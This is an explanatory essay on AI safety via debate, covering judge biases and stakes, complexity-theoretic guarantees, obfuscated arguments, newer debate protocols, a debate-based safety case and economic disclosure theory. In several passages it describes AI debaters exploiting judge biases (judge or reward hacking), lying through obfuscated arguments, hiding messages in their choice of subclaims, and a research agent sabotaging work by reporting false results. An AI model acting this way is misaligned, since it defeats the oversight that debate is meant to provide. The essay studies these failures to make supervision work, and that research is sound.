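# Can adversarial debate surface the truth when its judges have reasons to reward something else?

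## What debate asks of its judge

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Whatever one debater gains, the other loses. The judge can be a person, a panel, an audience or another AI model, and usually knows less than either debater. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics, detective stories and disputed claims about COVID-19.

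Two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge then decides who won. The judge can simply be told to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. Each debater aims only to maximise its own chance of winning. In the 2018 version the two may give the same answer, but experimenters mostly assign opposite answers, so one debater has to defend a false one.

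These rules do not reward a debater for being right. The hope that winning will require it anyway rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

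The two debaters follow a single line of argument about Alaska and Bali, each choosing the points they think most damaging to the other, rather than listing everything that matters. If both are skilled, that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out. So the judge only has to recognize that passports matter once a debater mentions them, and then rule accordingly. Irving and colleagues support their claim with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, but leave it to experiments to test whether the claim holds for human judges.

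### Work that people cannot check

People can teach a machine some tasks by demonstration, such as picking up a block with a gripper. They cannot demonstrate a backflip for a robot with an unfamiliar body, but they can watch two attempts and say which was better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning chatbots, people likewise choose between outputs, and training pushes the model towards what they chose. This fails once people can no longer tell a good output from a bad one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, gives the example of code whose behaviour judges cannot predict from reading it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) adds that many tasks are described too loosely for an automatic check, so people have to judge some part of the work, even when an AI agent's full output is too difficult for an expert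 to assess. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

The board game Go shows how an opponent might help. A novice cannot assess a move recommended by a program far stronger than any human. But a second copy of the program can play the best reply, and the two can play on to the end of the game, when the novice can judge the result by counting the score.

In the 2018 proposal, the judge's verdict serves mainly as a training reward, whereas a court's verdict decides one case. The debaters play many rounds, and training makes whatever preceded a win more likely to recur. After training, the system can answer without a debate. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a separate model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the rounds. A quirk in the human judges' verdicts would then influence debates that no person reads.

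In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model in this way on mathematics problems. The same model writes a solution as Alice and criticises it as Bob. A weaker judge model votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the remainder, so six votes out of eight give 0.75 and 0.25. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and Bob soon won almost every round, because the judge favoured long texts. In a single debate, this bias might have led to one wrong answer, but training on the judge's votes taught the model to write longer criticisms.

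Random mistakes by a judge do less harm than systematic ones, which the judge makes predictably on a certain kind of question or argument. A debater can plan to exploit systematic mistakes, whereas random ones just add noise, which slows learning. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call this exploitation judge hacking.

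To detect judge hacking, experimenters need ground truth, meaning correct answers against which they can score the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because each problem came with a reference answer, and they kept those answers out of debate training. They point out that anyone who had such answers for a real task would train on them directly instead of using an AI judge. Experiments on debate therefore use questions for which nobody strictly needs debate, and extending the results to other questions requires a separate argument.

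### Four ways to reach a wrong verdict

A judge may lack knowledge, which is the failure that debate is meant to repair. In the 2018 paper's only machine experiment, the judge was a small neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The debate must also be long enough for the judge to get the information it needs. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) works out how long that is in a model where each argument reveals one fact and the judge updates correctly on every fact revealed. If each debater has N turns and the answer depends on N facts or fewer, an honest debater can reveal all of them and the debate ends at the truth. If the answer depends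 on N + 1 facts, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

Giving a judge more information, however much, does not remove its systematic errors. The digit-reading network's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but Irving and colleagues found that it was particularly easy for a liar to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. People are prone to belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues worry that a debater who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes may be impossible to beat. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, report that an AI judge sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, while remaining more than 98% confident. Remedies for such errors include hearing each debate in both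 orders, polling several judges with different blind spots, and keeping debate away from topics that people are known to judge badly.

Style also sways judges, and unlike a confusion between 4 and 9, its influence carries over from one topic to another. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates around detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early anchoring claim, and left the other side's unchanged. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 participants, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

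That figure describes selected manipulations, not ordinary rhetoric, because the experimenters kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. No single technique reached statistical significance. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, which a sensible judge might properly have weighed. Still, where style is the problem, a rule about presentation can address it without changing the judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped the critic's runaway victories by limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer, though they acknowledge that a short critique may leave out an explanation the judge needed.

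The remaining failure can occur even when a judge knows the facts, reasons well and ignores the rhetoric. The judge may still rule for the wrong side because that verdict brings something the judge wants. A stake is anything a judge gains or loses from a verdict apart from its being correct, such as money, standing or the comfort of keeping a belief. Kovařík and Carey come close to this case when they distinguish judges who are "imperfect in predictable ways" from judges whom a debater bribes or coerces. They add that the debater need not be able to deliver the bribe or carry out the threat, as long as the judge believes it. But a judge can also have a stake before the debate begins, without anyone offering it.

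Work on AI oversight has paid little attention to judges who profit from the wrong answer. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, and this is not one of them: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning and limited expertise. Experiments tend to exclude such judges by rewarding accuracy. Liu and colleagues paid participants 50 cents extra for naming the real culprit, and Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, rewarded judges for choosing the answer marked correct. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues note that judging changes when a debate system answers the public's own questions, because users bring their own situation, values and goals to the verdict.

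A debater who only wants to win has no reason to distinguish among these failures. A judge's missing fact, known blind spot, taste for jargon or interest in the outcome each makes some speeches more likely to win. The debate's designer must distinguish them, because a remedy for one may not fix another. More evidence won't help a judge who already believes it, nor will a word limit correct the rulings of a judge who is paid to favor one side.

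### A judge with a stake

A small model makes the idea exact. Suppose that a judge has heard the debate and now thinks side A is right with probability p. A correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge. Ruling for A brings an additional s whether or not A is right, so s measures the stake in units of what a correct verdict is worth. Ruling for A then yields p + s on average and ruling for B yields 1 − p. The judge rules for A when p + s is at least 1 − p, which is to say when

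p ≥ (1 − s)/2.

With s = 0, the threshold is 0.5, and the judge picks whichever side looks likelier to be right. With s = 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.2. A judge who puts A's chances at 0.3 then expects 0.9 from ruling for A and 0.7 from ruling for B, so she rules for A even though she believes A is probably wrong. With s = 1, the threshold is zero and A always wins, because even a judge certain that B is right expects 1 from either ruling, and the rule gives ties to A.

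| Judge's p after the debate | s = 0 | s = 0.6 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A | A | A |
| 0.3 | B | A | A |
| 0.1 | B | B | A |

In the bottom row, evidence overcomes a moderate stake. To win, debater B must convince the judge that the odds in B's favour are more than (1 + s)/(1 − s) to 1. This threshold is 4 to 1 when s = 0.6 and 19 to 1 when s = 0.9, and a good document or a decisive test could produce such odds. The threshold rises to 199 to 1 when s = 0.99, and no evidence is enough when s = 1.

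The same arithmetic explains why a stake is hard to spot from outside. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts from the wrong prior belief. Suppose the fair starting odds on a question are even. A judge with no stake who wrongly starts at 4 to 1 for A will give the same verdicts as one who starts at even odds with a stake of 0.6. Debaters need the same evidence to win over either judge, so a record of verdicts cannot show which judge has the stake. Asking for a probability before the debate might show this if the stake attaches only to the verdict, because the mistaken judge would report 80% and the interested judge 50%. Better background information would correct the mistaken judge. The interested judge already has the right belief, so a remedy would have to change the payoffs, for instance by paying more for correct verdicts.

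If these verdicts are used to train the debaters, then at s = 1 the debater for A gets the full reward and the debater for B gets nothing, whatever either argues. Training works by comparing the rewards that different speeches earned, so when the rewards don't vary, neither debater learns anything about arguing well. If the debaters may choose their answers, both will learn to answer A. At s = 0.6, honest debaters for B still win where the evidence is strong. But where the truth is B and the evidence leaves the judge's probability for A at 0.3, training rewards the wrong side for a verdict that the judge does not believe. The debater for A also has an easier job throughout, since it only needs to leave the judge with a one-in-five doubt about B. Holding s fixed, as the model does, favors debate, because a debater that discovered the judge's stake could try to increase it by reminding the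 judge what it would lose by giving an unwelcome verdict.

### What debate has to beat

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. In direct judging, the judge answers the question without hearing any debater, so comparing accuracy with and without the debate shows whether it added to what the judge already knew. In consultancy, a single adviser is assigned a right or wrong answer and argues for it to the judge, who can usually ask questions. This resembles ordinary RLHF, in which one system tries to satisfy its evaluator and nobody is assigned to object. The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy therefore measures what the opponent contributes.

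Carro and colleagues used both comparisons on claims about little-known science and technology. Instead of using a separate direct-judging group, they asked each judge for an answer beforehand. About half of their human judges held a false general belief about the topic at the start. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Because the two groups began ten points apart, the nine-point difference at the end is a fairer measure of how much the opponent contributed than the difference in gains. With the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 as judge and no false belief planted, accuracy fell from 85.3% before the debate to 79.0% after it. This drop was not statistically significant, but direct judging can be hard to improve on when the judge probably knows the facts already.

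Both comparisons assume a judge whose verdict can change. A judge with a stake of 1 would choose A before anyone had spoken, and so would score the same under debate, consultancy and direct judging. That score would be the share of questions on which A was right.

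## The case from theory that honest debaters can win

Theorists of debate assume a judge who wants only the correct answer, cannot work it out alone, and never errs on the few small questions it can check. They then ask how hard a question this judge can settle when two far more capable debaters argue over it. Their answer depends on a liar having to keep a whole account consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one false statement in it. Suitable rules can force the liar to keep adding statements until one is simple enough for the judge to check.

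### Halving a false sum

Suppose the question is the total of eight numbers: 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 4, 7 and 6. The correct total is 43, but Alice claims 47. The judge has time only to add two numbers and look up one entry in the list. Whenever Alice claims a total for a stretch of the list, she must also give a total for each half of it. Bob then chooses which half to pursue.

| Round | Alice's claim | Her split | True split | Bob pursues |
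|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight make 47 | 17 + 30 | 17 + 26 | Last four |
| 2 | The last four make 30 | 13 + 17 | 13 + 13 | Last two |
| 3 | The last two make 17 | 7 + 10 | 7 + 6 | Last one |

The judge looks up the eighth number, finds a 6 where Alice needed a 10, and rules for Bob. Alice could have put the error elsewhere, or spread it out by claiming 19 and 28 in the first round, but she would still have lost. Two correct halves cannot add up to a wrong total, so every round leaves Bob at least one false half to choose. If Alice had claimed the correct total, 43, she could have answered every round truthfully, and whichever halves Bob chose, the judge would have found the number she reported.

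The judge has done three additions and looked at one number. Doubling the list adds one round, so a list of a million numbers needs about 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same halving in *AI safety via debate* to count prime numbers. Alice states how many primes lie below some very large number, Bob picks the half with the false count each time, and the judge ends by checking whether a single number is prime.

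The method works only if Bob knows which half is false and the judge reads the last number correctly. Both conditions are easy to meet with eight numbers. If the judge always misread that 6 as a 10, Alice would win, because she decides where to put her error.

### What an error-free judge can decide

Complexity theorists sort questions by the resources that a computer needs to answer them. The class P contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions for which a computer can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time if it is given a suitable proof. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE problems include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns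 and predicting a simulated physical system after an exponential number of steps. Theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and asked which questions it could decide. Alone, the judge can decide questions in P. If one system, Alice, proposes an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can decide questions in NP. If a second system, Bob, can reply, Alice wins only if she can make a statement that survives every possible reply, which is a stricter test than NP requires. Each further turn adds a layer to this condition, so Alice needs a statement such that, for every reply, she has a further statement, and so on. A standard theorem in complexity theory shows that every question in PSPACE can be written in this form, with a number of layers that grows only polynomially. Debaters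 play through the layers one at a time, so with optimal play on both sides, the polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge applies a fixed rule without error. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from it that a weak judge need not limit how much a system can learn, and they infer that there must be some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' skill matters. Whether people are above that level is an open question that the theorem does not resolve.

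Human judges would also have to accept the unfamiliar rule that one refuted point decides the debate. A school debating team loses marks for every argument it leaves unanswered, but here a debater may ignore nine arguments and refute the tenth, because following a single line of attack keeps the debate short. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who has seen a speaker's weaker point exposed may still believe the speaker's more moving one. The rule also works badly when a case consists of many weak pieces of evidence, none of them essential. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated it.

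### Revealing a digit pixel by pixel

The digit experiment described earlier, from the same paper, tests a judge that lacks information, since only the debaters see the whole image. The experimenters trained the judge network on small random sets of pixels and left it unchanged during the debates. Pixels are verifiable evidence, meaning a debater can withhold one but cannot forge it.

The improvement reported earlier comes from six-pixel debates in which the liar had to name one false digit at the start and stick to it. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge's best guess was wrong.

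| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar uncommitted | Honest side wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, commitment adds 25.5 percentage points, more than twice the gain from debate without it. It matters for the same reason as in the example of summing eight numbers, where Bob could catch Alice out only because she had to state both halves before he chose one. The experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image and counted the image as a win for honesty only if the honest side won all nine, so commitment did not make the test trivial by cutting ten possible digits to two.

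With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second.

These debaters used a search program instead of learned strategies. It explored 10,000 continuations before each move and could run the judge network to see how it would respond. The results therefore approximate perfect play against a judge whose reactions both sides can predict. They are good evidence that well-chosen facts can compensate for missing ones. The judge network had no beliefs about the subject and was given no prose, so the experiment cannot show how debate fares when a judge is biased by prior beliefs or swayed by persuasive writing.

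Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version with photographs of cats and dogs. Two players see the photograph and argue in ordinary language, and each may reveal one pixel per game. From informal play, Irving and colleagues report that lying is extremely difficult, but they give no figures. If Alice falsely says that a spot is green, Bob can use his pixel to expose her, and if he doesn't, he has in effect conceded the point.

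### When the truth takes longer to show

Kovařík and Carey keep the assumption that the judge acts in good faith and reasons flawlessly, but still find questions on which the true answer loses. The judge in their model knows in advance how likely every combination of facts is, learns one fact per turn, and stops listening after a fixed number of turns. Each debater's reward depends on how much closer its answer is than its opponent's to the judge's final belief.

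Suppose the question is whether all ten parts of a machine are sound, and each part has an even chance of being sound, independently of the others. In fact all ten are. Each debater has five turns. The honest one uses them to show the judge five sound parts, and the other says nothing relevant. Proving that all ten parts are sound would take ten turns, so the judge has to estimate the chance that the five unseen parts are sound too, which is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The debater who answered "almost certainly not" therefore wins, even though nobody said anything false and the judge made no mistake.

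The rules of the halving game would prevent this by requiring the doubter to say which part is unsound, so that the judge could inspect that one part. Kovařík and Carey's debaters only disclose facts and never have to commit to a specific claim about what they have left out. For questions that no rule can shorten, Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater argue that there is too little time to settle the matter, and having the judge reward a justified admission of ignorance. If the judge rewards such admissions too readily, both debaters will learn to plead ignorance about everything.

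The model is more encouraging when each argument is an independent piece of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a particular car. Each debater then reveals its strongest evidence first, and it no longer matters who speaks last. The judge's remaining error depends only on how unequal the two sides' undisclosed evidence is. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest testing a debate by swapping the order of speaking. If the swap changes the debaters' rewards by a lot, the debate probably isn't leading the judge to the truth.

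### Flaws that neither debater can find

Making the doubter name the faulty part of an argument creates a new difficulty, which Beth Barnes called the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, at least one of which has a false answer. The honest debater is then sure that the argument is wrong but cannot tell which step to challenge.

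*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with prime numbers. In the example, x is the product of two very large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal what divides x. Nobody knows a fast way to find the divisors, and the widely used RSA encryption system relies on that. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and says that no range contains a divisor. Bob must choose the range where she is lying, then the smaller range within it, and so on, which amounts to finding a divisor. Both debaters have run the test and know that she is lying. But Bob can only guess where, so he will almost certainly end up at a number that does not divide x, just as Alice said.

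This example does not contradict the PSPACE theorem, because a debater with unlimited computing power could find the divisors, but no real system has that power. The judge also can't just accept Bob's word that there is a mistake, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. *Debate update* reports no way to tell a certain class of obfuscated dishonest arguments from honest ones. Barnes concluded that either debate would have to be limited to kinds of argument in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, or supervisors would need some other reason to trust what the models have learned.

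### Writing out every step

One reply is to forbid compressed arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set two requirements for a debate between systems with limited computing power. The honest debater should not have to work much harder than it would to solve the problem alone, and the number of human judgements should stay fixed however long the computation becomes. Their protocols meet both requirements by making the debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can recheck each step, so Alice cannot hide an error, and he directs the judge to the step that fails. For a long legal contract, the judge would read a small, fixed number of sentences.

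This theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a device that answers any small question and whose answers define what is correct. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, then extend the results to one whose answers vary at random. The drawback of the method is that it requires a long written argument. In the software example from the prover-estimator paper, a programmer would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

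Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of such a record the judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the question and the transcript together, to be sure of a correct verdict. The computation can be represented as a circuit, a network of elementary logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to identify Bob's gate, then three more for its output and two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge therefore reads about 23 bits.

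The same method works on the judge's own procedure. Alice simulates how the judge would evaluate the whole debate, Bob points to an error in the simulation, and the judge checks that one place. The judge can therefore settle every question in PSPACE by inspecting a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for an input of length one million, whatever the difficulty of the question, which is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on the whole input. The general bound, however, also depends on how complicated the judge's procedure is. If the circuit for that procedure grows with the cube of the input's length, the bound for the same input is still only about 63 bits.

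The assumptions are harder to accept than the constant. Alice can simulate the judge only if everybody knows exactly how the judge reaches a verdict, which holds for a published algorithm but not for a person or a large language model. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether the saving survives without it. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because a person can check one logical gate in a moment but may need a morning to decide whether a contract clause is fair.

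If an argument is written out in full, the opponent may not be necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) construct protocols in which a single system proves its answer to the judge under questioning. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, these protocols work if the computation can tolerate a small share of wrong human judgements or if the judgements follow a certain algebraic pattern. Human opinions are unlikely to follow such a pattern, but the first condition is plausible for some tasks. The next reply to obfuscation depends on a condition similar to the first.

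### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to keep arguments short without letting a dishonest debater hide a flaw in them. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She divides that subclaim in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for its parts. If these imply a different probability for the subclaim than the one he gave before, and Alice predicted the direction of the change, she earns a reward proportional to its size. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who shows late in the debate that Bob's probabilities are inconsistent more than recovers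 whatever she lost earlier.

Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on all ten of her subclaims, and one of them is false but neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then rejects her conclusion with certainty while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she repeats the tactic within that subclaim, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

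But a dishonest Bob could say the same about ten subclaims that are all true, and Alice would again find each of his estimates only slightly wrong. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are less sensitive to small errors in their parts, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the correct answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are combined. When ten subclaims must all hold, a 0.1 probability of error in each can be enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 10. When a conclusion needs only a majority of studies and two-thirds support it, at least a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

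Under this condition, an honest prover who can answer all the subclaims does well against any estimator. An honest estimator can also, on average, avoid losing to a dishonest prover, even one who uses an unstable argument. The system therefore errs on the side of rejecting claims, and even a true claim fails if the prover knows only unstable arguments for it. Most mathematical proofs are unstable because one bad step ruins them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to software that checks formal proofs.

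The theorem's history is a reason for some caution. An early preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three other researchers found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.

The guarantee also has practical limits. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, but the extra factor in the proof grows as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its method for constructing one consults the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it on a question whose answer they do not know, and training would have to find the strategy some other way. In one attempt to train language models under this protocol by reinforcement learning,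 the theory's assumptions did not hold.

### A protocol that forbids fragile arguments

The October 2026 paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob may then object that her argument is too fragile, and if a calculation confirms this, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with important ones more likely to be picked, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something the judge can check.

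Suppose that Alice's claim holds if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and she says that 66 of them are and do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one-in-four chance of finding a bad one. If she says that only 50 qualify, a single bad paper among them could make her claim false, and Bob's chance of picking it might be as low as 1 in 50. The rules treat that argument as too fragile, so Alice loses.

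Bob's chance of catching a lie falls with each level of the argument. With ρ = 4 and two levels, it is at least 1 in 16 per debate. Over fifty separate debates on the same question, he would catch a lie about 96% of the time. Checking everything would mean looking at nearly 10,000 items (99 × 99).

This improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. The guarantee holds for each question separately, rather than only on average across many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on the strategy Alice had chosen, which makes training harder.

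However, the theorem requires a perfect judge. Under the theorem, one loss in fifty debates is enough to conclude that Alice is lying, because an honest Alice never loses when the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge makes random mistakes in 5% of debates, an honest Alice will lose at least one of the fifty about 92% of the time. The designer could instead measure how often Alice loses, since an honest Alice would lose 5% of her debates and a liar about 11% or more, but telling those rates apart takes many more debates. Measuring the rate doesn't help if the judge always misjudges the same papers, because those errors don't average out.

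*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do substantially better on a given argument if the judge is a black box, meaning that it answers questions but the debaters cannot inspect how it works. All earlier theoretical work on debate makes the same assumption. The authors write that a protocol might have to read the "code" behind human judgement to do better. They consider this implausible but leave room for some weaker relaxation of the black-box assumption.

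Treating the judge as a black box also means that, in these models, the correct answer to a large question is whatever follows from the judge's answers to small ones. If judges regularly overrate papers from famous universities, honest debaters will lead them to the conclusion that follows from overrating those papers, and all the guarantees will still hold. The same is true if a judge's stake in the outcome biases the answers to small questions. The mathematics doesn't protect against these biases, because it includes no other standard of truth to compare the answers with. The format may offer some protection, since a judge who sees only one paper, and does not know which debater will benefit, has less opportunity to favour a side.

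### From winning debates to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest and continues the training while the agent is in use. The argument rests on four claims:

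1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the debate game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become significantly less honest during deployment.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

The theorems mainly address the second claim, since they describe games in which the best strategy is honest. The first and third claims concern training and use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the sketch's requirements as a trusted reward signal and assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Convergence means that training reaches the strategies that are best in theory. Exploration matters because training can reward only behaviour that the agent has tried, so an agent that never tries an honest answer on some topic will not learn that honesty is rewarded there.

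Honesty may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater who follows the rules and says only true things can still use the transcript to pass on information it should not disclose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had raised a related worry about debaters hiding messages in their choice of subclaims, and they acknowledge that the safety case still has many gaps.

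The verdicts need not be perfect, but they have to reward correct answers reliably enough that honesty serves the agent better than dishonesty on every kind of question it will face. The fourth claim allows for occasional failures, which might include scattered mistakes by the judge. But mistakes caused by the judge's stake in the outcome would all favour the same side, and more training would make the agent better at defending that side.

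## The economic case for letting interested parties argue

Economists came to this problem by studying courts, lobbying and advertising, where the people who know most about a question often want a particular answer. They ask what such a person will reveal to a decision-maker. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional view that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a shrewd listener may not need the competition, and that a less shrewd one benefits from it only under certain conditions. Evidence in their model is verifiable, like the pixels in the digit experiment.

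### What silence gives away

Suppose an inspector has graded a used car from 1 to 5, and every grade is equally likely. The seller can show buyers the certificate or withhold it, but cannot alter it. Buyers know that the certificate exists, and they pay more when they expect a higher grade. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect a 3, so a seller with a 4 or a 5 does better by showing the certificate. Buyers then realise that a silent seller has a 3 at most, and they expect a 2, so a seller with a 3 shows it too. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, which gives a seller with a 2 a reason to show the certificate. Only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing it, so buyers treat silence as a 1.

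Economists call this unravelling. The buyers learn everything from one self-interested party, without an opponent to contradict it, because they assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts find that this works if the listener is strategically sophisticated, knows what information there is to disclose and knows what the speaker wants. A buyer who isn't sure whether the inspector ever saw the car, for example, can't conclude from silence that something is wrong with it.

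Buyers also have to follow the reasoning to its end. A buyer who stops after the first step values a silent seller's car at 2, so a seller whose car is worth 1 profits from hiding the certificate. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran a disclosure game of this kind in the laboratory. Senders showed good results and withheld poor ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, also considered the argument in light of people who reason only a few steps ahead.

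### A naive judge between two rivals

An opponent can present evidence that a naive listener would not notice was missing. Suppose a farm accuses a factory of polluting a river. There are five equally informative laboratory reports, and both parties have copies of all of them. Three implicate the factory and two clear it, so the correct verdict is for the farm. A naive judge counts only the reports presented. A sceptical judge knows that there are five and assumes that any report a party withholds would hurt its case.

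| Who speaks | Reports shown | Naive judge rules for | Sceptical judge rules for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm only | Three against the factory | Farm | Farm |
| Factory only | Two for the factory | Factory | Farm |
| Both | All five | Farm | Farm |

When only the factory speaks, the naive judge sees two reports for the factory and none against it, and gets the case wrong. The sceptical judge works out that the three missing reports must be bad for the factory. When the farm can also speak, it produces those three reports, and the naive judge reaches the right verdict by counting. She doesn't need to know how many reports exist or what either party wants.

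Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition can reduce or even remove the listener's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the listener is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, only competition and scepticism together are enough. The first result is probably the best support economics offers for debate, because a judge who supervises a much more capable AI system can hardly expect to outguess it.

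### What the result takes for granted

The parties must be unable to forge evidence. If the factory could forge two more clean reports, the naive judge would count four to three in its favour. The farm would then have a reason to forge reports too, and the count would depend on which side could forge more.

Whatever the truth is, at least one speaker must also want the listener to know it, a condition Gentzkow and Kamenica state in general form. The farm and the factory meet this condition because one loses whenever the other wins. Two drug companies arguing over whose pill works better fail to meet it if both pills damage the kidneys and both companies know it. In an AI debate, the rule that one side wins exactly when the other loses meets the condition for a question with two possible answers. But if neither debater is defending the correct answer, neither has a reason to mention it.

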